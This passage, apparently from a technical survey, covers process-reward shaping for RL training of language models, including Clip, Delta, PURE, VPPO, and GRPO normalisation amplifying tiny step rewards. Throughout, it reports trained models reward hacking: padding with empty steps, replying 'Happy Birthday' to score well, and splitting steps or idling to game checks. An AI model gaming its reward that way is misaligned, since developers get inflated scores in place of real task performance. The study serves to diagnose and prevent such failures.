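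Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes PRM rewards only where they would rank a wrong solution above a right one. It uses a reference value U*, the largest PRM reward obtained from a given point in the solution, or zero if that is negative. ADOPS raises the PRM reward of a right solution to at least U* and caps that of a wrong solution just below 1 + U*. Right solutions also receive the outcome reward of 1, so they total at least 1 + U*, while wrong ones total less. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but like the bounded reward, ADOPS can still score a policy that is always wrong above one that is sometimes right.

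Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, whose lines are each labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor. They added each solution's labels to its outcome reward. With the original labels, 10.6% of all solutions had the highest total for their question, and about three in ten of those were wrong. Labels of this size easily break the bounded-reward condition, because two extra good lines outweigh a right answer.

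A further 44.8% of the solutions were correct but did not rank first. Forbes and colleagues count these as changes to the optimal policy, which is strictly correct, but ranking one correct solution above another does not reduce accuracy. GRM and ADOPS eliminated both kinds of error, while an earlier correction, Delta, did not. For GRM, though, arithmetic guarantees this result. The team analysed existing solutions and trained no models, so the experiment shows that PRM labels can favour wrong answers, but not that either correction produces a better model.

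### The case for a deliberate mismatch

All of these methods leave the best policy unchanged. But a learner with limited time or ability may never get near that policy, and it might do better on the developer's goal by pursuing a different goal.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, make this argument by separating the reward an agent learns from and the fitness function its designer uses to judge it. They define the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular agent to the highest expected fitness over the environments it might face, and this reward need not resemble the fitness function.

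In Singh and colleagues' experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many produced higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the hunger-based ones penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some rewards favoured avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent ate little. A step reward for useful intermediate work could likewise lead a model to do that work at the expense of the final answer.

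In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) linked the benefit of an added reward to the agent's limits. Their agent is a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors, and in one version the bird cannot see a worm until it reaches it. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 1,200. With the best reward they found, which gave most of its weight to actions the bird had not tried recently, it ate about 14,900. A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked ate about 23,000.

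In another version, the bird sees everything but can plan only a limited number of moves ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two more moves of planning would have. With eight or more moves of planning, enough to find any worm, it made no difference. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

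A language model that learns from a few attempts per problem is certainly a limited learner. The argument also fits the small search agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained on partial credit, which at first did better on exact match than agents trained on exact match itself. But both older experiments found their rewards by searching through many candidates and measuring each on the designer's true goal, so the argument supports training on a different reward only when somebody checks the result against the outcome.

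### Is step-level feedback necessary?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcomes alone contain enough information to learn from. If they didn't, developers would have to accept the risks of step rewards. The paper compares two sets of recorded rollouts, one listing the true reward for each step and the other listing only the total.

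Their method recovers the missing step rewards from the totals. It takes a set of candidate reward models and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, by least squares. It then fills in the step rewards on a second part of the data and hands them to any algorithm that needs them. With n rollouts of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

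H^(3/2) √(C log(K/δ) / n)

where K is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the policy takes some step more often than the policy that collected the data.

Since the bound grows only as a power of H, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder statistically than step feedback, up to polynomial factors. These factors can still be large. If solutions become twice as long, keeping the bound fixed takes eight times as many rollouts. The proof assumes that the true step rewards add up to the outcome and that the correct reward model is among the candidates. It doesn't cover a PRM that rewards a quality the outcome doesn't measure, such as clear reasoning.

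Coverage is the harder condition for language models to meet. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, it is 1,024 times as likely to produce that rollout. C can be far smaller than this when many rollouts pass through the same states, which is why the theorem improves on earlier analyses. But when the state is the entire text so far, only one rollout leads to any given last step, and C is as large as the ratio for whole rollouts. Standard guarantees for step feedback depend on the same C, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, though both may require an impractical amount of data. If the recorded rollouts never include a right answer, C is infinite for any policy that finds one. The theorem therefore does not help with the groups of failed attempts that lead many developers to use step rewards.

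Jia and colleagues also show which step rewards a developer can safely derive from outcomes. One common method has the model finish the solution many times from each step, and uses the estimated probability of success as that step's reward. This probability is a Q-function, and they prove that training on it can lead to a worse policy. Training on the advantage function, which here is the change in the probability of success from one step to the next, avoids this problem, whichever fixed policy is used to compute it.

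The potentials in the pen problem can be read as probabilities of success, with the final one replaced by the outcome. Solution A's changes are +0.3, +0.3 and +0.2, and B's are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, which add up to the same totals as in the table, 0.8 and −0.2. If the model instead earns the probabilities themselves, A gets 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.3 and B gets 1.3. If B then repeats the 17-dollar total on four extra lines before its wrong answer, each line earns another 0.8, and B scores 4.5, almost twice as much as A. Under the advantage function, the extra lines earn nothing because they don't change the probability of success.

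## How can the training reward rise while answers get worse?

When the training reward is the sum of positive step scores, a model can raise it by padding any solution, as with the four extra lines in solution B. The reward then rises even if the model's answers get worse.

### How padding raises a summed reward

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a useful step and 0.2 to an empty one, such as "Step done". A right answer earns 1, and λ is 0.2. One solution reaches the right answer in five useful steps. Another has the same five steps and the same answer, plus 45 empty steps just before the end. Their rewards are

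Five steps: 1 + 0.2 × (5 × 0.9) = 1.9

Fifty steps: 1 + 0.2 × (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.2) = 3.7

The padded solution earns almost twice as much reward as the short correct one, so training makes it more likely. Even with a wrong answer it would earn 2.7, still more than the short correct solution. Each empty step adds 0.04, so 25 of them add as much reward as a right answer.

The model still gains reward by adding empty steps, because their score is low but positive. Whenever it could finish, stopping adds nothing more from the PRM, while writing another step first adds 0.04 and still lets it give the answer later. Only the token limit ends this, and a solution that reaches the limit before its answer loses the outcome reward. If the scores were negative, every step would lower the total reward, and the shortest solution would do best.

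### An early controlled experiment

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with several rewards and compared the results on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is similar to GRPO but learns its baseline with a second network. A right answer earned a "success reward" of 5, and they added the PRM scores with a weight of 1, the same ratio as in the example above.

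| Training reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With a score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| With PRM scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With normalised PRM scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With normalised PRM scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
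| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the training questions. After one epoch with PRM scores, greedy accuracy had fallen by more than half, and it fell further in later epochs. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the collapse. A learned model that scored each solution as a whole made almost no difference, so the harm came from the step scores and not from adding a learned reward.

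The solutions had become long and empty. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", with no working, and the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total reward was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps, even if the total includes the success reward.

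The PRM's training labels may be part of the cause. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had a larger model continue the solution from that step eight times and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step seldom prevents a right answer, so this rule will usually label it correct.

They also checked the explanation without training a model. They padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence, then compared each padded solution's reward with the original's. If the padded version gets a higher reward, training will favour padding. With summed PRM scores, adding nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the reward enormously.

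Two common remedies also failed the padding test. With a penalty for each step, adding nonsense or repeated steps still raised the reward a lot. Averaging the scores over the steps failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times, presumably because repeating a sentence that scores above the average raises the average. Averaging limits the reward a solution can get from its steps, but a model can still increase its reward by repeating its highest-scoring sentence. The test needs only a few solutions and the reward code, so a team can run it before training.

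Researchers have since found padding in other tasks. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), small models earned a reward for each sentence that agreed with a given text, and they learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The remedy was a penalty based on how closely each sentence resembled the most similar earlier one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques earned a process reward for matching critiques by people. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its responses grew very long and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

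### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections that put an upper limit on the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each PRM score s_k and replaces any positive result with zero:

r_k = min(s_k − η, 0)

No step can then earn more than zero, so the total can't exceed the outcome reward. With η at 0.5, a useful step in the example earns 0 and an empty one loses 0.3 before weighting. In the padding test, the total fell further as the padding grew. But the protection depends on the threshold, because padding that scores above η receives no penalty. If a necessary step scores below η, the penalty creates an incentive to leave it out.

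The second correction, Delta, rewards differences between neighbouring scores. In a solution with K steps,

r_k = s_k − s_(k+1) for k < K − 1

r_(K−1) = s_(K−1)

r_K = 0

If five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, their rewards are +0.1, −0.1, +0.2, +0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The other scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so a solution's total is λs_1 + R_out however long it is. A PRM score is at most 1, so the total is at most 1 + λ.

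The first step's score doesn't cancel, and the model can influence it. Delta failed in the analysis by Forbes and colleagues because the weights let a good first step outweigh a right answer. The weights that Gao and colleagues used don't allow that.

Another, subtler weakness of Delta is that it gives an extra step before the end slightly more credit than finishing, although the extra step adds nothing to the total reward. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, this sum is λs_k + R_out for every step but the last, and R_out for the last. Applying Clip before Delta removes the extra step's advantage, because clipped scores are never positive.

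Combining Clip and Delta gave the best greedy accuracy, 31.44%, only 0.86 points above the success reward alone. On MATH's 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Across the other five models, the combination's effect on greedy accuracy on MATH ranged from a loss of 0.42 points to a gain of 0.68. The evidence of a real benefit is stronger with random sampling, where all six models gained between 0.41 and 1.84 points. Still, Clip and Delta mostly prevented the harm that the PRM scores would otherwise have done.

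### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each one by its lowest step score, and the new method, PURE, trains the model on the same quantity. If w is the worst of n steps, the credit for step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

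Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. A few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one in a sum but not in a minimum, as Pan and colleagues point out. PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum that is easy to add to existing code. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is a small constant, so the lowest scores dominate, then sums the results as usual.

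The table below applies each rule to the five-step and fifty-step solutions, with λ at 0.2, η at 0.5 and the exact minimum:

| Rule | Five steps, right | Fifty steps, right | Fifty steps, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.90 | 3.70 | 2.70 |
| Clip | 1.00 | −1.70 | −2.70 |
| Delta | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Padding increases the reward only when the step rewards are summed. Clip penalises padding so heavily here that the padded right answer earns less than zero, which is what a wrong answer in five good steps would get.

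A solution from PURE's training shows a second problem with sums. The model was asked to rotate one complex number around another. It wrote three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then six solving steps, which scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summation gives the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gives all six solving steps negative credits, so training encourages planning and discourages solving. A response that stopped after the plan would get 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. With the smoothed minimum, all nine credits are negative, and the lowest, −0.32, belongs to the first wrong step.

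Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM built from human step labels. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed step scores failed after 25 updates, with or without answer checks. By update 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. PURE reached 49.3% with PRM scores alone, and training on answer checks alone reached 48.3%. PURE did best, at 53.3%, with PRM scores on every problem and answer checks on a tenth of them. The PURE runs needed about 30% as many updates as training on answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

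The gain from 48.3% to 53.3% is less reliable than it looks. One 40-problem benchmark, where correct answers rose from 24 to 33, accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. The figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run. On the other two models, the combination beat answer checks alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points. The difference between the minimum and the sum is much larger and is the stronger result.

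Taking the minimum did not fully prevent reward hacking. In every run that used PRM scores alone, the model eventually learned to raise them without solving the problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at update 270, when accuracy fell sharply while the PRM reward rose. The model was replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writing nothing. A PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows. Taking the minimum makes this worse in one respect, because each additional step is another chance of a low score.

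Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, but a different one appeared when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores. At update 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting repetitive solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model began repeating itself in slightly different words, which the repetition measure did not detect. The PRM did not detect the repetition either, because its training data had no examples of it.

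Another failure occurred when the team computed the baseline from the average reward per step, which gave solutions with more steps lower advantages. The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines and its entire solution counted as one step. A baseline computed over tokens fixed this.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the underlying weakness remains. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports using PURE's method to train Qwen2.5-7B with two different PRMs, one of them built without human labels. The model hacked both before training ended. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on PRM scores alone, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. These problems are very hard for so small a model, so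 the result shows reward rising without any gain in accuracy, rather than a good model getting worse.

How the model hacked the reward depended on the PRM. When the PRM estimated the chance of success and the last step's score served as the reward, the model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. When the PRM detected errors and the lowest step score served as the reward, the model avoided mistakes by writing very little. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the rise in reward to changes in style.

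### Tying step scores to the chance of a right answer

Another way to stop padding is to make sure that a step can never add to the total. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, do this with conditional reward modelling. Their reward model estimates h_t, the probability that a solution goes irreparably wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The estimated chance that the whole solution is right is the product of the terms 1 − h_t. Each step earns

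r_t = log(1 − h_t)

which is zero at best, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance of a right answer. If every step has a 2% risk of error, five steps total −0.10, which corresponds to a 90% chance of success, and fifty steps total −1.01, or 36%. An empty step with no risk earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, but shaping's guarantee does not apply because the potential isn't zero at the end. They deliberately leave it nonzero so that the final potential can replace the outcome reward when the method runs without an answer check. The model's protection is therefore only as good as the estimates of h_t.

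In their experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward from an ordinary PRM rose while accuracy fell and responses became long and repetitive. Training with conditional rewards remained stable and, without answer checks, reached an average accuracy of 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for the ordinary PRM. Much of the lead over PURE comes from AIME 2024, where the conditional-reward model solved 13 of 30 problems and the PURE model solved 8. With answer checks added, the conditional-reward model solved 10, which shows how unstable results are on so few problems.

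Stable training seems to require both the conditional estimates and the logarithm; negative rewards alone are not enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which is never positive either, and the model learned to write very short responses. They then kept their own reward model but used 1 − h_t without the logarithm, and response length collapsed again, even though positive rewards should favour more steps. Accuracy on MATH problems was 71.4% in both cases, compared with 77.8% for the full method. But the reward model still reads from left to right, so a short, irrelevant reply could in principle score close to zero, the maximum.

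### Using the PRM only to find the first error

The designs above all train the model on the PRM's numerical scores, which are hard to check because nobody knows the right score for a step. The position of the first error is easier to check, since people can label it. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the PRM only to locate that error, in a method called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO).

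VPPO gives a right answer a reward of 1 and ignores its steps. If the answer is wrong, VPPO uses the PRM to find the first step that scores below 0.8, and gives a reward of α, usually 0.5, at the end of the correct part before it. VPPO therefore rewards good steps only when the answer is wrong, whereas some other methods reward them only when it is right. A wrong solution can receive α only once, so adding steps cannot raise its reward above α.

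In the pen problem, solution B goes wrong on its third line. Its first two lines each get a credit of 0.5, and the third gets 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average, which is about 0.58 if all lines are equally long, so the two good lines get −0.08 each and the bad one gets −0.58. With outcome rewards alone and the same kind of baseline, all three lines would get −0.5. VPPO could still reinforce the good lines in B if all four solutions were wrong. It does not address the two mistakes in solution D.

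A PRM can find the first error in a solution much more reliably than chance. On 1,700 wrong solutions with human labels, the PRM that Liu and colleagues used picked the correct step 63.2% of the time and an earlier step 25.0% of the time. It found no error in 4.5% of cases, where VPPO gives no extra reward. In the remaining 7.3%, it picked a step after the first error, and these are the only cases in which VPPO rewards a mistake.

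Even so, the first version of VPPO encouraged a new kind of padding. If a long step contains a mistake, the whole step counts as wrong. If the model splits that step into ten short ones and the mistake is in the eighth, the first seven count as correct, so more of the text gets the extra credit. The model learned to do this, using 26 steps on a simple problem about linear functions, compared with four after a later fix.

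The fix withholds the extra credit from the end of the correct part, over a stretch as long as the question, so splitting a step just before the error gains little. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.7% accuracy over eight benchmarks with GRPO, 34.4% with the first version of VPPO and 35.4% with the fix.

Part of that improvement comes from VPPO leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is unrelated to step rewards. When Liu and colleagues made the same change to GRPO, its accuracy rose to 34.0%. VPPO beat this version by 1.4 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 1.0 and 1.5 points on two other models. VPPO's accuracy hardly changed for values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's.

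The same experiments included a method that averages the PRM scores, which removes the direct reward for extra steps. It scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than GRPO on all three models. But it gave the average step score four times the weight of the right answer, so a wrong solution with good step scores could easily outrank a right one with poor step scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that weighting than against averaging.

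VPPO still depends on the model to divide its own solution into steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that withholding credit near the error only reduces the incentive to split steps, and that the best length to withhold probably varies by task.

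## Why can a step reward with a tiny weight still dominate training?

When a step reward encourages padding or some other trick, lowering its weight λ may change nothing under GRPO. The algorithm divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, and in some groups lowering λ shrinks the standard deviation as much as it shrinks the rewards.

### How λ cancels

Suppose every rollout in a group has the same outcome reward R, and S_i is the sum of the step rewards in rollout i. The shaped reward is R + λS_i. The group's mean is R + λS̄, where S̄ is the average of the sums, and its standard deviation is λσ_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the sums. The advantage is therefore

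A_i = (R + λS_i − R − λS̄) / (λσ_S) = (S_i − S̄) / σ_S

which contains neither R nor λ.

Take four failed rollouts with step scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At λ = 0.1 their rewards run from 0.02 to 0.08, and at λ = 0.01 from 0.002 to 0.008. The table gives the advantages, and also shows what happens if the rollout that scored 0.4 has the right answer:

| Step score | All wrong, λ = 0.1 | All wrong, λ = 0.01 | One right, λ = 0.1 | One right, λ = 0.01 |
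|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.65 | −0.59 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 1.73 (right) | 1.73 (right) |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −0.51 | −0.57 |

In the group with a right answer, the outcome dominates and lowering λ brings the three wrong rollouts closer together, as a developer would expect. But only the step scores distinguish the rollouts in the group without a right answer, and this is true at either weight.

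Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation isn't quite exact. With a constant of 0.000001, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 before the advantages in the first two columns halved.

Apart from that constant, the division gives every group the same mean squared advantage, 1, as long as its rewards differ at all. A group of four failures whose rewards differ by a few hundredths of a point therefore affects the model about as much as a group of right and wrong answers. This means the step reward's influence depends heavily on how many groups have only one outcome. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. These groups would otherwise have no effect on training,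 but a step reward of almost any size gives them full influence.

The same cancellation occurs when every answer is right, where it may be harmless or even useful. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without an answer key. A solution earned 1 if it agreed with the majority answer and −1 if it didn't, plus or minus at most 0.05 for a feature such as the model's confidence. They note that the weight of this small term roughly cancels when all the solutions agree. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was still about two points higher with the term than without it.

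Standardisation can also cancel out a large bonus. If every right answer in a group earns the same extra reward and wrong answers earn nothing, the bonus increases the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, as *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. So λ alone is a poor guide to how strongly an extra reward will affect training.

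### An agent that learned to be predictable

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026), Wang tested the effect on agents. The study lists 74 preregistered training runs, or arms, a few of them unfinished at publication. Wang preregistered them by posting cryptographic fingerprints of the predictions before the runs finished.

Most of the runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent has 50 steps to complete a task. It receives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with 0.1 subtracted for an invalid action. At each step it also predicts where it will be next, whether it will see any objects, and what state a container will be in. A program checks the prediction and adds a step reward of λ times the change in accuracy since the previous step, with λ usually at 0.1. These step rewards telescope, so at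 that λ they total at most 0.1 over a game, a hundredth of the reward for success.

Eleven runs kept this reward and left GRPO's division unchanged, and all of them collapsed. Nine were on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. On ALFWorld, the 4B model's success rate rose to 34.4% by update 25, began to fall at about update 45 and reached zero at update 85. The 8B model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero at update 65. The 1.7B model barely improved and reached zero at update 30. All three ended with a prediction accuracy of 1.0 and a success rate of 0, and their games ran to the 50-step limit.

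Wang replayed 12 games with the collapsed 1.7B model and 12 with a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. An agent that stays in one place and repeats the same action can predict its next observation perfectly. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't simply sit in a dark room. Only 0.5% of the collapsed model's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% of the healthy model's, so a developer who watched only for malformed output would have seen an improvement.

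The collapse reinforces itself because, as successes become rarer, more groups fail completely and the prediction reward determines more of the updates. In one run, the share of all-fail groups rose from a little over half to 100% and stayed there. With no successful rollouts, the outcome reward could no longer correct the model.

### The λ sweep and the pooling of steps

Wang repeated the 4B run with two smaller weights:

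| λ | Typical size of amplified advantages | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |

Reducing λ tenfold made no visible difference. This fits the cancellation, but the penalty for invalid actions could also explain it. At λ = 0.01, a step's prediction can add at most 0.01 to its reward, while an invalid action subtracts 0.1. If penalties caused most of the variation in reward within a group, the advantages would barely depend on λ even without the cancellation. Wang acknowledges this possibility but did not log how much each term contributed. The better evidence that the prediction reward caused the collapse is that the baseline runs had the same penalty and never collapsed, and that the failed models ended up predicting perfectly.

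Wang's software treats every step of a game as a separate sample, so it computes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group of four rollouts, up to 4 × 50 = 200 of them. A standardised value among 200 numbers can reach about 14, so advantages of 7 or 9 are possible. If the software standardised over only four numbers, one per rollout, no advantage could exceed about 1.7.

Normalization can turn a small reward into a large advantage. Suppose a group has 200 steps and no successes. Prediction accuracy rises by 0.5 on four of the steps, so at λ = 0.1 each gets a reward of 0.05, and the other 196 get zero. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so each of the four steps has an advantage of 7. The advantage is still 7 at λ = 0.01, because the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation all shrink by the same factor.

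Pooling also explains why telescoping gave no protection. Telescoping limits the total reward for a game, but not the size of the individual updates. Suppose accuracy goes up by a half on one step and down by a half on the next. The two rewards cancel in the total, but the algorithm standardises them separately, giving the first a large positive advantage and the second a large negative one.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

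Three things had to be present for the collapse on ALFWorld: the prediction reward, the division by the standard deviation, and the all-fail groups. Wang removed each in turn. All the runs below used the 4B model and the same seed:

| Run | Training-time validation | 140-game re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
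| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward standardised separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Random noise instead of prediction reward | 23.4% | – |

The first column is the average of a run's last six validation scores, each from only 32 games, and has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The second column comes from 140 games that Wang played with the final checkpoint. Even those scores have 95% intervals of about eight points either way, and the intervals don't include the variation between seeds. Some results differ a lot between the columns. For example, the 8B baseline went from 32.8% to 45.0%, and a run that rewarded the model for reporting confidence went from 49.5% to 38.6%.

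Removing only the division raised the success rate from 1.0% to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline. Two other baseline seeds finished at 39.1% and 51.6%, so the result shows a full recovery but no gain from the prediction reward. The run with neither the division nor the prediction reward did at least as well in both columns.

Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the result, 39.6%, is about ten points below the baseline, and suggests the filter discarded too much data (23% to 77% of the samples in each update). But in the larger evaluation the gap to the baseline is only 2.2 points, so the filter may have hurt performance very little.

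In the noise run, Wang tested whether amplification does harm even when the model has nothing to exploit, by replacing the prediction scores with random ones that varied by the same amount. Success ended 26 points below the baseline but never stuck at zero. Amplified noise seems to be enough to damage learning, while a complete collapse seems to also require a score that the model can raise. Even such a score may not be enough, because a run that rewarded only increases in accuracy was also open to manipulation but ended at 28.1% without collapsing.

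Changing the group size made no lasting difference. With the same total number of rollouts, groups of 4, 8 and 16 reached zero at updates 85, 135 and 80. The choice of algorithm mattered more:

| Algorithm | Divides by the group's standard deviation? | Success with prediction reward | Its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, which also compares individual steps | Yes | 0.0% | – |
| PPO, with a learned baseline | No | 37.5% | – |
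| RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other rollouts | No | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++, which standardises over the whole batch | No | 48.4% | 55.2% |

REINFORCE++ is the most informative of these because it divides by a standard deviation taken over many problems, so a group of failures isn't scaled by its own standard deviation. These are single runs with scores measured during training, so they support separating the runs that collapsed from those that didn't, but not ranking the rest.

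The prediction reward can dominate even when a group doesn't fail completely. WebShop gives each purchase a score between 0 and 1, so rewards within a group are rarely identical, but when they are close together, differences in the prediction reward can still dominate. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, the baseline reached 60.4%, compared with 1.0% for the run with the prediction reward, which never got above 9.4%. Removing the division brought that run back to 59.4%. With 1.18 million products, the run with the prediction reward kept up with its baseline for about 60 updates before it collapsed, so a short pilot could miss the problem.

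There is good evidence for the collapse, which occurred at three model sizes and in two environments, but less for the explanation of what prevents it. Nearly all the runs that test a remedy used one seed, every comparison used a Qwen3 model, and Wang tried one main design of prediction reward. The runs also used a quarter of the usual training budget.

### Taking the reward away

Developers often plan to use a shaping reward only at the start of training. Wang tried this by lowering λ gradually to zero, and the result depended on when λ got there. On a slow schedule, success began to fall at around update 57, when λ was still 0.068, and success was zero by about update 85. On a fast schedule that ended while success was still rising, the collapse didn't happen and success finished at 40.1%.

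The slow run did not recover in its last 30 or so updates, when λ was below 0.01. Wang describes this stretch as effectively ordinary GRPO, which is an overstatement because a λ of 0.01 was enough to cause a collapse in the sweep. However, a model whose accuracy is stuck at 1.0 no longer gets any reward for changes in accuracy anyway. A more direct test resumed training a collapsed model from its checkpoint at update 125 with the division removed. The largest advantages fell from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but the model had no successes to learn from, so success stayed at exactly zero in all 11 validations over the next 50 updates.

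This makes early warning valuable. Wang's rule raises an alarm once the entropy of the model's outputs (a measure of how varied they are) has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and games last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then tested the rule on 14 others. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 updates before success fell permanently to near zero. It also raised an alarm for one of the 11 runs that hadn't collapsed, the one that rewarded confidence.

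Entropy alone would have been a poor signal, because it also fell sharply in the run without the division while that run was winning more games. The rule has had only a small test. It was never checked against five later collapses, and a different step reward would need its own version of the accuracy condition. Verma's results give some support to the broader idea of watching behaviour. When Verma trained a search agent, the number of turns per attempt changed about 15 steps before the reward fell.

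### A length penalty with the same effect

The cancellation applies to any extra term in the reward. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) demonstrated it with a penalty of up to λ for long answers. In a group of wrong answers, the shortest one gets the highest reward, so the model learns to give up quickly.

Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 40 updates, starting from about 71.5% accuracy. With the weight λ at 0.3, plain GRPO ended at 8.0% on average over four runs, and its answers shrank to a few tokens. It ended at 5.5% with λ at 0.1 and at zero with λ at 0.5. When Yu gave zero advantage to every group whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, accuracy rose to 75.4% with λ at 0.3 and to more than 73% at the other two weights.

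The filter only works if it looks at the right number. In verl, a single setting names the score that decides whether a group has any variation. The usual recipe names accuracy, but a user can choose the total reward. Yu ran the same training both ways:

| Filter checks | Final accuracy | Updates that needed more samples |
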